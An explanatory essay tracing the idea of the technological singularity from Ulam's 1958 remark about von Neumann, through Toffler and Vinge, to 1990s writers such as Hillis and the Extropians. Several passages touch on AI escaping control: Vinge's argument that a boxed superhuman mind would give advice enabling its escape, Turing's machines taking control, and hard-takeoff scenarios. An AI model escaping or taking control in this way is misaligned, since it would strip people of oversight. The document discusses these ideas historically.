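# Kurzweil's definition of the technological singularity and its origins

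## Where did the word come from, and what did von Neumann's generation mean by it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change transforms human life beyond anything that came before. Writers disagree about what would mark it. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) collected sixteen answers, some from people who never used the word, and left the seventeenth for the reader. One popular answer is the point when humans can no longer keep up with technological change. On this view, the trigger is self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the research or design work needed to build more capable AI.

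Many accounts credit that definition to Ray Kurzweil and the 1990s. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological singularity* says the idea gained ground in that decade and cites Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence by 2045. Kurzweil, an American inventor born in 1948, worked on machines that read print aloud, built electronic keyboards, and later joined Google. The credit is doubtful because the closest match in Kurzweil's own words comes from questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and because a mathematician had already applied the word to technology in 1958.

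### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity of a function is a point where the function stops behaving as it does everywhere nearby, usually because its value has "shot off toward infinity", in the words of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). For example, the function 1/x equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. The curve is smooth everywhere else.

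A singularity often involves infinity, but it doesn't have to. Donoho (2023) points out in *Data Science at the Singularity* that a noticeable break in behaviour between before and after is enough. For example, a V-shaped graph is finite everywhere but has a singularity at its tip, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1.

Physicists likewise use the word for places where a theory breaks down, and their usual example is the centre of a black hole. Halving the radius of a ball of fixed mass makes it eight times as dense, and halving it again makes it sixty-four times as dense as it was at first. Inside a simple, non-rotating black hole, general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) sets no lower limit on how small the collapsing matter can get, so the equations end in zero size and infinite density. Most physicists take that infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies, not as something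 anyone could measure.

The singularity is also different from the event horizon, the boundary around it from which no light returns. Writers on technology often confuse the two. Kurzweil explains the name by comparing it to the physicists' term, but then describes the horizon, past which it is hard to see.

So the word was ambiguous before anyone applied it to history. It can mean that something becomes infinite or breaks down, or only that our description of it stops working. For a technological singularity to be infinite, some quantity must grow without limit by a finite date, and whether any does depends on the growth formula. A singularity in the weaker sense requires only a future that present ways of thinking can't describe.

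### Four ways to fall behind

"Keep pace" can refer to at least four abilities, and people could lose one while keeping the others.

Understanding a new technology means being able to explain how it works, and for a long time no single person has been able to do this for every technology. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for his friend, Ulam (1958) recalls that von Neumann, among the broadest mathematicians of the century, regretted that nobody could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. If keeping pace requires one person to understand everything, people had already failed by the 1950s, even within a single subject. The more sensible test is whether each new thing has somebody who can explain it to everyone else.

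Predicting a technology's effects is a different skill from understanding how it works. The engineers who built the first car engines understood them but could not have foreseen the suburb. Prediction also doesn't give people control, which is the ability to decide whether and how a technology comes into use and to stop it if necessary. Physicists in the 1950s understood the hydrogen bomb and could predict in some detail what it would do to a city, but this did not determine how many countries would build one.

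People can also contribute, meaning that their work still adds something at the frontier. The statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965, the runaway improvement that follows once machines design better machines, is mainly about losing this ability. People who had stopped contributing might still understand new work for quite a while, much as a student can follow a proof they would never have found.

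Anyone who wants to date a singularity has to choose whether it means the point at which people can no longer predict progress, understand it, or contribute to it. A forecaster could argue that progress became unpredictable long ago, even though people may still be able to contribute to it. Kurzweil's 2005 wording, in which progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow, fits the loss of understanding best, though it could also include the loss of the ability to contribute.

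### One sentence from 1958

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for John von Neumann. The editors of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* received it on February 8, 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann died. Von Neumann, born in Budapest in 1903, had worked on quantum theory, game theory, the early electronic computers and the hydrogen bomb. Ulam, a fellow mathematician, had known him for twenty-five years.

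Ulam mentions the singularity in only one sentence. He recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue". The sentence before it describes von Neumann's milder worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science and turn to "entirely different things", and the next paragraph is about his jokes.

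Later writers have relied heavily on this passing remark. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) counts it as the first explicit use of the term in a technological context and credits the term to von Neumann. That goes slightly beyond the evidence. Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on the worry about science, but not on the singularity. He gives no date for the conversation and describes only what it "centered on". The word may have been von Neumann's, or Ulam may have chosen it to summarize the conversation.

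Later writers who copied the phrase have obscured this uncertainty. Danaylov presents it as something von Neumann said. Donoho, quoting by way of Kurzweil's 2005 book, attributes to von Neumann a sentence that begins "The history of technology", but Ulam's sentence begins differently. Danaylov also repeats a second definition attributed to von Neumann, in which technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". That would be very close to the keep-pace definition, but Danaylov calls it alleged and gives no source.

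The two men may have had a technical meaning in mind. In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. An ordinary infinity, like that of 1/x at zero, is more predictable because the function's size grows from whichever side one approaches.

A textbook example of a mathematical singularity is the function e^(1/x) at zero. As x approaches zero from the right, the function grows without limit, reaching about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and a 44-digit number at x = 0.01. From the left, it is about 0.00005 at x = −0.1 and falls towards zero. No value assigned at zero can therefore make the function continuous there. If x can be complex, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number in any neighbourhood of zero, however small.

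A page later, Ulam borrows another term from the same subject, writing that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where we know it, in the only way consistent with the known part, but it cannot extend the function onto an essential singularity. Together, the two passages suggest a future that we can extrapolate from the past only up to some point, which would make the singularity remark mostly about prediction.

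I would not lean on it too hard.

The link between the passages is an inference, and Ulam's words about human affairs are stronger than needed to describe a mere failure of forecasting. Donoho thinks "essential singularity" and "could not continue" are both overdramatic, and suggests "a new era of unprecedented rapid change" instead. He also guesses that illness and the Soviet bomb had made von Neumann gloomy. Ulam's recollections offer some support for this. He reports that von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War were mostly right, but that after 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and it did not come.

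Ulam's sentence describes technology as accelerating, but he does not explain why it should go on accelerating, what would happen at the end, or when the singularity would come. Nor does he mention machines cleverer than people, although the idea was already around. Alan Turing, in a 1951 paper that Danaylov quotes, expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. Von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata, with the nervous system in mind. Ulam's report includes none of this, which is why the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing" as his own.

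Acceleration was already an old theme by then. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats the von Neumann story as part of the "lore" of the movement that later formed around the singularity, and points to a forerunner whom that lore tends to omit, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini describe the first use of "singularity" as a hypothesis about exponential progress nearing a vertical limit. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention a curve, so that description fits Adams better.

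### Von Neumann's own account

Von Neumann's fullest statement in his own words is *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for the June issue of *Fortune*. He was then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. The editors who introduced the essay called his outlook "constructive pessimism".

Von Neumann starts by observing that since the eighteenth century, industry had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and that each made the other two more effective. He thinks that for the most part these improvements did not speed up human activities, because reaction times, habits and other facts of physiology and psychology set the pace of most of them. Instead, firms, states and armies did larger things, over larger areas, in about the same time as before.

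This worked as long as there was room to expand. Von Neumann calls this room a geographical and political safety factor, and thinks it absorbed the main tensions that technology created. But the earth has a fixed size. By the middle of the twentieth century, the effects of technology were approaching the scale of the whole planet, and there was no room left to absorb further acceleration.

The problem appeared first in war. Von Neumann writes that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be adequate military units. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a conflict before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as Manhattan Island would have been against the weapons of 1900. This is a clear case of failing to keep pace with technology, and the failure is one of control, because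 defenders may fully understand the new weapon and still respond too late.

Von Neumann expected the same pattern in peaceful technology over the next twenty-five years. Energy might become as free as air within a few decades. Computers, some of which already had 10,000 vacuum tubes, would take on industrial control and economic planning. Climate control interested him most. He noted that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about a degree Fahrenheit, and that a thin layer of coloured matter spread over the polar ice could melt it, for an investment on the order of what railways had once cost. Action in the Arctic might then control the weather in temperate countries. Each nation's affairs would merge with every other's more thoroughly than they already had under the threat of war.

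Von Neumann thought that a government ban on dangerous technologies was a "pseudosolution". He argued that the branches of science and technology depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, a ban would work only if it ended all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate, and even military secrecy, which tries to isolate only a small part of science, lasts perhaps five years. A ban would also have to apply worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. His most important objection was that prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He preferred the abolition of war, but doubted that fear and practical good sense would bring it about.

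His advice was therefore modest. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and the only safety available was relative. It depended on a long run of small, correct decisions, made day by day or year by year, and on new political forms created as they were needed. He declined to describe those forms in advance, since experience showed that nobody can predict how technology will change society and that most first guesses are wrong. He left open whether people could adjust fast enough, but remarked that the species had come through similar tests before. He asked people for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

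Some of his first guesses were wrong. By 1980, energy was not free and nobody controlled the climate. But the core of his argument depends only on technologies having planet-wide effects and political units being smaller than the planet, and both conditions hold in the nuclear case.

Von Neumann's essay "Can We Survive Technology?" describes a mechanism, which Ulam's sentence does not, and gives a rough time horizon of 1980. It does not describe a singularity, because human affairs continue, with more politics. People remain the inventors throughout, so their ability to contribute is never in doubt, and von Neumann treats automation as a tool for factories and planners.

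In a short piece on atomic defence reprinted in the same volume, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown a thousandfold in ten years. He used this to make a point about ballistics, though later writers would use the same kind of growth to argue that machines will overtake the human mind. The essay is not a reliable guide to his conversation with Ulam, which may have taken place years earlier or later, but it is the best evidence that his worries about accelerating technology concerned states and weapons.

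### Toffler's future shock

Unlike von Neumann and Ulam, the American journalist Alvin Toffler dwelt on the ordinary people who have to live through these changes. He worked closely with his wife, Heidi Toffler, on *Future Shock* (1970), which sold millions of copies. He had coined the title phrase in a magazine article five years earlier to describe the stress and disorientation that people suffer when they meet "too much change in too short a time".

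Toffler modelled future shock on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a society whose signals make no sense. A traveller can go home, but Toffler expected millions of people to feel this confusion at once because their own society had changed around them, leaving them nowhere to return to. To convey the acceleration, he divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent some 650 of these in caves. They had writing only for the last seventy and the electric motor only for the last two, and most of the goods in daily use appeared within the 800th. The picture is vivid, but it depends on which milestones Toffler chose.

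Toffler's account of how change harms people is more specific than anything in Ulam or von Neumann. Things, places, jobs, friendships and organizations all pass through a person's life more quickly, which Toffler calls transience. More of what people encounter is unfamiliar, and they have more options to choose from. Each of these changes requires attention and decisions, and people have a limited capacity for both. Toffler argued that people pushed past that limit become anxious or apathetic, cling to old routines, or fall physically ill.

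For his account of the illness, he drew on research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who assigned points to life events (100 for the death of a spouse, 50 for marriage) and found that people with high totals were more often sick afterwards. This is the weakest part of the argument. The correlations were modest, and the highest-scoring events, including bereavement and divorce, long predate modern technology. The research shows that upheaval can wear people down, but not that technology had sped up the upheavals or that a whole society could pass its limit together.

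Toffler's idea also fits awkwardly among the four senses of keeping pace. A person might understand each new device, and even have helped to invent it, and still be exhausted by the succession of them. Future shock occurs when people can no longer adapt. Because the capacity to adapt varies, the condition spreads gradually and has no single date; some people already have it and others never will. Toffler also thought it was treatable. He recommended that people deliberately keep some parts of their lives stable, that schools teach children to think about the future, and that society screen new technologies before releasing them. The last proposal faces von Neumann's objection that useful and harmful techniques cannot be kept apart for long.

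*Future Shock* mentions computers and robots, but its argument does not depend on machines smarter than people, and Toffler did not call the overload a singularity. The word was applied to that kind of overload later, in a story by Marc Stiegler that *Analog* published in April 1989. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character in the story describes "Singularity" as a time when "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character credits the idea to Vinge but gets the name wrong.

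## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the Singularity?

Vernor Vinge defined the Singularity as the creation of minds greater than human ones, and he kept to this definition from 1982 until at least 2018. He saw the rush of change that overwhelms people in Stiegler's story as only a consequence of the Singularity. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000 while writing science fiction.

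### From a conference panel to a novel

Vinge had the idea before he called it the singularity. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he traced it to "Bookworm, Run!", his 1966 story about a chimpanzee with a computer link that gives it human intelligence. He first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In the 2001 interview excerpted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled thinking that a machine as intelligent as a person would very soon make things very different. Because "the creative impetus would not be from us", the result would be in some sense unknowable.

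Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", and said that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He gives the 1983 date in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, where he calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Some pages, such as History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, mistakenly date it to January 1993, which would move the idea's first printing into the decade usually associated with Kurzweil.

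In *Omni* he also complained that this had made it impossible for writers like him to tell realistic stories about an interstellar future. He said that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the difficulty in another way. Its characters have sealed themselves in fields where no time passes, and they emerge to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century. Some call this the Extinction. One character disagrees, arguing that since the nineteenth century, people who extrapolated trends had reached conclusions that sounded absurd but came true, such as vehicles faster than sound by the mid-twentieth century and men on the moon a bit later. By 2200, the character continues, people could raise human intelligence itself, on which all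 other progress depends. By about 2250 they could probably have achieved any goal that anyone can state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but not ones the speaker could understand.

The character therefore calls the disappearance a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The new models are beyond human intelligence. Since the characters slept through the event, Vinge never has to describe it.

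### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. He starts from the claim that technology will soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and gives four ways this could happen. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

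Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but the routes are not fully independent, because a stall in computer hardware would set back all four. He writes that all but the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and in notes he added to the essay in 2003, he says that the biological one also depends on it indirectly.

Vinge then describes a runaway in which progress speeds up greatly once a greater intelligence drives it. He sees no reason why that progress should not include making still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale. He credits Good with the essence of this idea but thinks Good stopped short of its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

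Vinge concludes from this that existing ways of thinking about the future will fail. He describes the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He calls the change an exponential runaway, but he gives no growth formula, and his argument does not require any quantity to become infinite.

He supports this mainly with an analogy to evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Selection tests each variation on living creatures, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". A species in a cooling climate might take thousands of generations to grow thicker fur, as the animals with thin fur die. A person can imagine the winter and make a coat within days. Vinge says that running such "what if's" in our heads lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran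 them much faster still would leave people roughly as far behind as other animals are behind us now.

The analogy makes a large increase in speed plausible, but speed alone would not make the future incomprehensible, so Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. If it ran a million times faster than ours, it would have about 19,000 years to think in one of our weeks. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asks, expecting the answer no. We could presumably follow a weakly superhuman mind's output at our own pace, as later scholars can follow the work of several generations. Our models would therefore fail mostly because of strong superhumanity, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like.

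Vinge thinks science-fiction writers ran into the problem first, because they make their living by working out in detail what technology may do. More and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. Even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a time after humans. Writers found ways around the wall. Vinge told Blaschke that one was a huge disaster that sets technology back, and that in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he had divided the galaxy into zones that limit how far progress can go. The trouble these informed people had imagining the future is some evidence about the future, but it is also evidence about what makes a good story, which needs characters readers can follow.

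Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity if it was possible at all. Von Neumann had thought bans hopeless because the sciences are so entangled. Vinge argued instead that advances in automation all bring such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His only example of such a law comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman mind and use its advice, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them useful advice that also enabled it to escape.

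### Intelligence amplification

In the popular definition, self-improving AI triggers the Singularity, but that is only one of Vinge's four routes to it. He thought another route, intelligence amplification (IA), was probably much easier. IA means raising human ability with tools, networks or implants instead of building a separate artificial mind. Vinge argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in people, so it ought to be simpler to build on human abilities than to work out what we are and then reproduce all of it in a machine. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

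Much of the paper lists projects. Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and decision software to take guidance from its user as well as give it. He also considered direct links to the brain. A link of only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. The Internet was developing fastest, and he thought it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

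Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, but he concluded that he could not promise this. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. People have also evolved over millions of years to compete in deadly ways, so a machine built from scratch might be more benign.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge still gave a reason to prefer amplification: it might let researchers "keep up as events slide closer and closer to the edge of the runaway". So he thought people might keep pace for a while on the way to the Singularity if they chose the right route.

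### Why fast progress was not enough

Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence in the 1993 paper but writes that von Neumann seems to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". He adds, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

That glut, in which people would have more technology than they could take in, is close to what the keep-pace definition describes, but Vinge would not call it a Singularity. He returned to the point in a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. There he calls creating things smarter than humans, or becoming such things ourselves, the "fundamental crux". Without that, he thought, progress too fast for people to understand probably would not happen. On this view, superhuman intelligence is what causes people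 to fall behind.

Vinge (2007) describes one way in which people were already falling behind. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, he cites "Edelson's Law": the number of important insights that nobody is making grows exponentially with time. He blames breakneck technological progress and "the failure of merely human minds to keep up", and adds that people might begin to catch up if progress slowed. The talk was about futures without a Singularity, so he plainly did not think that such a failure was enough for one.

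Vinge had allowed for such a future from the start. His 1993 paper describes a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every year, it would take about ten years to close a gap of a thousand and thirty-three to close a gap of ten billion.

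If the gap was that large, or if machines cannot think at all, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, before anyone closed the gap. Each generation of hardware is more complicated to design than the last, and engineers would be unable to keep the doublings going without machines intelligent enough to take over the design work. People would have some very powerful computers, but "nothing would ever 'wake up'" and the runaway would never start. This would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in 1969, and had himself said that superhuman intelligence would upset his prediction.

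Ten years later Vinge decided that he had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity. In the 2003 notes he writes that even with enough computing power, people might never learn to organise it, because software would become too complex for them. He half-jokingly proposes a law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware improves a thousandfold each decade, then after ten, twenty and thirty years it is a thousand, a million and a billion times better. The base-10 logarithms of those numbers are 3, 6 and 9, so the maximum effectiveness of software would rise by only the same fixed amount each decade.

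In the 2007 talk, Vinge turns this into a history called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Huge software projects collapse, demand for faster chips disappears because nobody can use them, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further progress. In 2040, nerds in old-folks' homes ask where the Singularity is. Vinge then sketches three longer-term futures: a return to nuclear confrontation, a stable golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries. According to the summary that accompanies the recording, the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), he thought the cycle was the most probable. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

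### The forecast and its symptoms

In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave no probability for this forecast, which he based largely on the steady improvement of hardware.

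He stuck to the range. In 2003 he called it reasonable. In June 2008 he repeated the 2030 limit in an essay for *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and others, 2008), a special report by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In notes for a July 2010 talk, he repeated both dates in answer to friends who asked whether events were on schedule. He was still saying 2030 in an interview for Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018). The novelist Bruce Sterling complained in a 2004 talk for the Long Now Foundation, *The Singularity*, that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. His complaint was premature because Vinge's range had not yet begun. Vinge died on 21 March 2024, according to Mark Pesce, who interviewed him in 2019, and the range now has four years left.

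The only substantive change is the exception for catastrophes. Vinge told Richard Marshall, in *time will tell*, that he should have said in 1993 that an unrelated disaster, such as a large nuclear war, could derail progress. The exception is reasonable, and the forecast is still testable because Vinge will have been wrong if 2030 passes without either a catastrophe or a superhuman intelligence.

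Vinge also described signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. When Vinge began writing, it seemed easy to think of ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. Other artists would run into the same wall as science-fiction writers. Comic-book writers already had, and were wondering how to create spectacular effects once technology could produce anything visible.

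These symptoms would be poor evidence that a Singularity was near, because ordinary progress could produce all of them even if no superhuman intelligence ever emerged. Vinge's signs of failure are more useful because they distinguish a future without a Singularity from one with it. The signs are hardware trends that flatten for lack of design ability and large software projects that fail no matter how much money people spend on them.

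Vinge expected little warning of the Singularity. He thought it would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". In 2003 he distinguished a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades or more, from a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours. In the 2008 essay he imagined an experiment that transforms the world within hours, and compared it with the Slammer worm, hostile software that, as he told Orban, reached nearly every vulnerable machine it could in about twenty minutes. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* took him to mean that the Singularity would probably come this way. He was more careful with Orban, calling a hard takeoff imaginable and frightening but adding, "I'm not saying that's the way it's going to be."

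The same essay adds a fifth route, "Digital Gaia", in which the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes a superhuman being. In Vinge's Internet scenario, people, their networks and their databases together become superhuman. He thought this scenario would leave the most room to argue about whether a Singularity had happened, even though the event is supposed to end the human era.

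### Unknowable to whom?

Vinge chose the name "Singularity" because people would be unable to know what lies beyond it. In *Singular Visionary*, Kevin Kelly's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*, he says that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". By 2005 he had softened this, saying that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before.

Vinge told Orban that when he first used the term "Singularity", at a 1982 conference, Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec argued that someone who took part in the transition would find it smooth and perfectly intelligible, and he intended to "ride that curve". If that is right, the transition's unpredictability depends on the observer's position.

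Vinge largely conceded the point. He told Orban that things smarter than us may be as far beyond us as an interview is beyond a goldfish, but that this may be moot if we become smarter ourselves on the way. An example he gave Marshall supports Moravec. If the Singularity came through amplified human intelligence, he said, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, and find it as obvious as balancing your chequebook. So the world after the Singularity is unknowable to people who stay as they are. Vinge had told Blaschke much the same, that it is unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity".

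Some critics go further than Moravec. According to the SF Encyclopedia, they argue that some version of the Singularity has already happened, because earlier generations could not have predicted our networked life. Vinge has a better answer to this objection, which depends on the difference between failing to predict something and being unable to learn it. A clerk from 1900 would not have foreseen the mobile phone but could learn to use one in an afternoon and, with a good teacher, understand how it works, whereas no teacher could make the goldfish understand it. In the 2010 notes Vinge says that the Singularity would differ in kind from agriculture and the Industrial Revolution because the most intelligent players afterwards would be beyond us.

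This answers the claim that it has all happened before only if human understanding has a limit that teaching cannot raise. Vinge's evidence for that limit is the comparison with animals, but people, unlike goldfish, have language and can ask for an explanation. A superhuman mind that wanted to explain itself might help them understand a good deal.

Vinge was also willing to describe what might follow the Singularity. In 1993 he wrote of minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, and in 2007 he suggested that AIs would keep humans around as a backup. He replied "About four hours" when his host asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to spare them.

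The answer was presumably a joke, but the other guesses were serious, and they fit "less knowable" far better than "completely unknowable". The superhuman intelligence in his definition does not depend on the observer in this way. If technology produced a mind that surpassed people at every intellectual task, that would meet Vinge's test even if Moravec had lived through the change and found it smooth.

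## How did other writers of the 1990s define it?

Other writers of the 1990s used Vinge's word for different things: the moment when progress is fastest, the limit of what anyone can forecast, a jump in economic growth, or a loop in which machines improve themselves. None defined the singularity as the point at which people can no longer keep up with technological change, though some came close. By September 1998, every part of the popular definition was in circulation.

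### Programs that nobody could explain

Danny Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines, the company behind the 1992 workshop on the brain's computing power that Vinge described. In *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter of John Brockman's *The Third Culture* (1995), Hillis explains why he had given up on engineering a thinking machine part by part. He thought it would take three hundred years, so he turned to evolution inside the computer.

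To get a program that sorts words into alphabetical order, he had the machine write perhaps a hundred million random sequences of instructions, run them all, and keep the 10 percent that came closest. The machine then swapped subroutines among these and added some mutations to produce a new generation. Each generation took a few milliseconds. The resulting program sorted more efficiently than any he could have written by hand, but he was "unable to tell you how it works".

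Hillis said that people were now using such programs to make faster computers, which would run the evolution faster still. Nobody quite understood what the process could do, he said, so "in a sense it's getting ahead of us". Shortly afterwards he added, "We're close to the singularity", without defining the word. He said that extrapolating the trends into the next century led him to a point where "something incomprehensible will happen". It might be the creation of intelligent machines, or telecommunications might merge people into a global organism.

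Hillis's book for the general public describes machines that help to make better machines, acceleration, and people falling behind. In his account, people mainly lose understanding, a prospect he found "both frightening and exciting". He kept some control over his sorting program, since he chose its purpose and could test whether it worked. He also pointed out that passengers trust a human pilot, whose mind is also a product of evolution that nobody can explain.

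### The Extropians' definitions

The Extropians were a largely Californian circle of technological optimists who gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey wrote the entry on the singularity for the group's list of frequently asked questions. Part of the list survives in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a later, edited copy by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues. Eder and McCluskey describe a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture supports more people, which puts more brains to work, so the next technology arrives sooner. Physical limits such as the speed of light must eventually slow the process down. They define the singularity as the time in between when progress is fastest, and call it "singular" because it happens only once.

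This definition describes an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Its slope is greatest in the middle, and nothing becomes infinite. The definition does not require a superhuman mind. People might recognise the moment only afterwards, once progress had begun to slow.

Eder and McCluskey instead treat Vinge's singularity as a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. They expect it to recede as time passes, because "the horizon moves with us". This is a sound objection to any definition based purely on forecasting, since a limit that stays thirty years ahead is never reached. Vinge's own definition avoids it because the creation of a superhuman mind would happen at a particular time.

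Eder and McCluskey are less careful about dating the singularity. Their entry on timing gives about 2035 as the most common guess and supports it with arithmetic from 1998. A brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing at most 1,000 times a second, which makes 10^17 bits per second. A 300-megahertz chip processed about 1.9 × 10^10. An employer could buy about a hundred PCs for the cost of hiring one engineer, but together they would still be too slow by a factor of 50,000. If price-performance doubled every two years, closing that gap would take sixteen doublings, or thirty-two years. Computers would then begin to add a great deal to the world's brainpower, but by Eder and McCluskey's definition the singularity should come later, when progress stops getting faster.

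The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg collected the Extropians' vocabulary. When someone on their mailing list asked for a singularity glossary in July 1997, he pointed to the terms on his website and suggested related ones, including "now shock", which seems to echo Toffler's "future shock". On the singularity page of that site, the *Transhuman Page*, Sandberg admits that there is "no clear definition". He writes that the term usually means a future time when society, science and the economy change too fast for anyone to imagine the outcome "from our present perspective", and people become posthuman. The page is undated, but it links to Hanson's discussion of September 1998, so this version is probably no older than that.

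Sandberg attributes the difficulty to the speed of change, as the keep-pace definition does. But for Sandberg the difficulty is in imagining the change beforehand, and "from our present perspective" leaves open the possibility that people living through it could follow it well enough. Sandberg also reprints a less respectful entry from another glossary, which calls the singularity "The Techno-Rapture".

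### Yudkowsky and Broderick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI, got the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from September 1998, he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". A few months after reading the book, he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay on 18 November and described it as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human".

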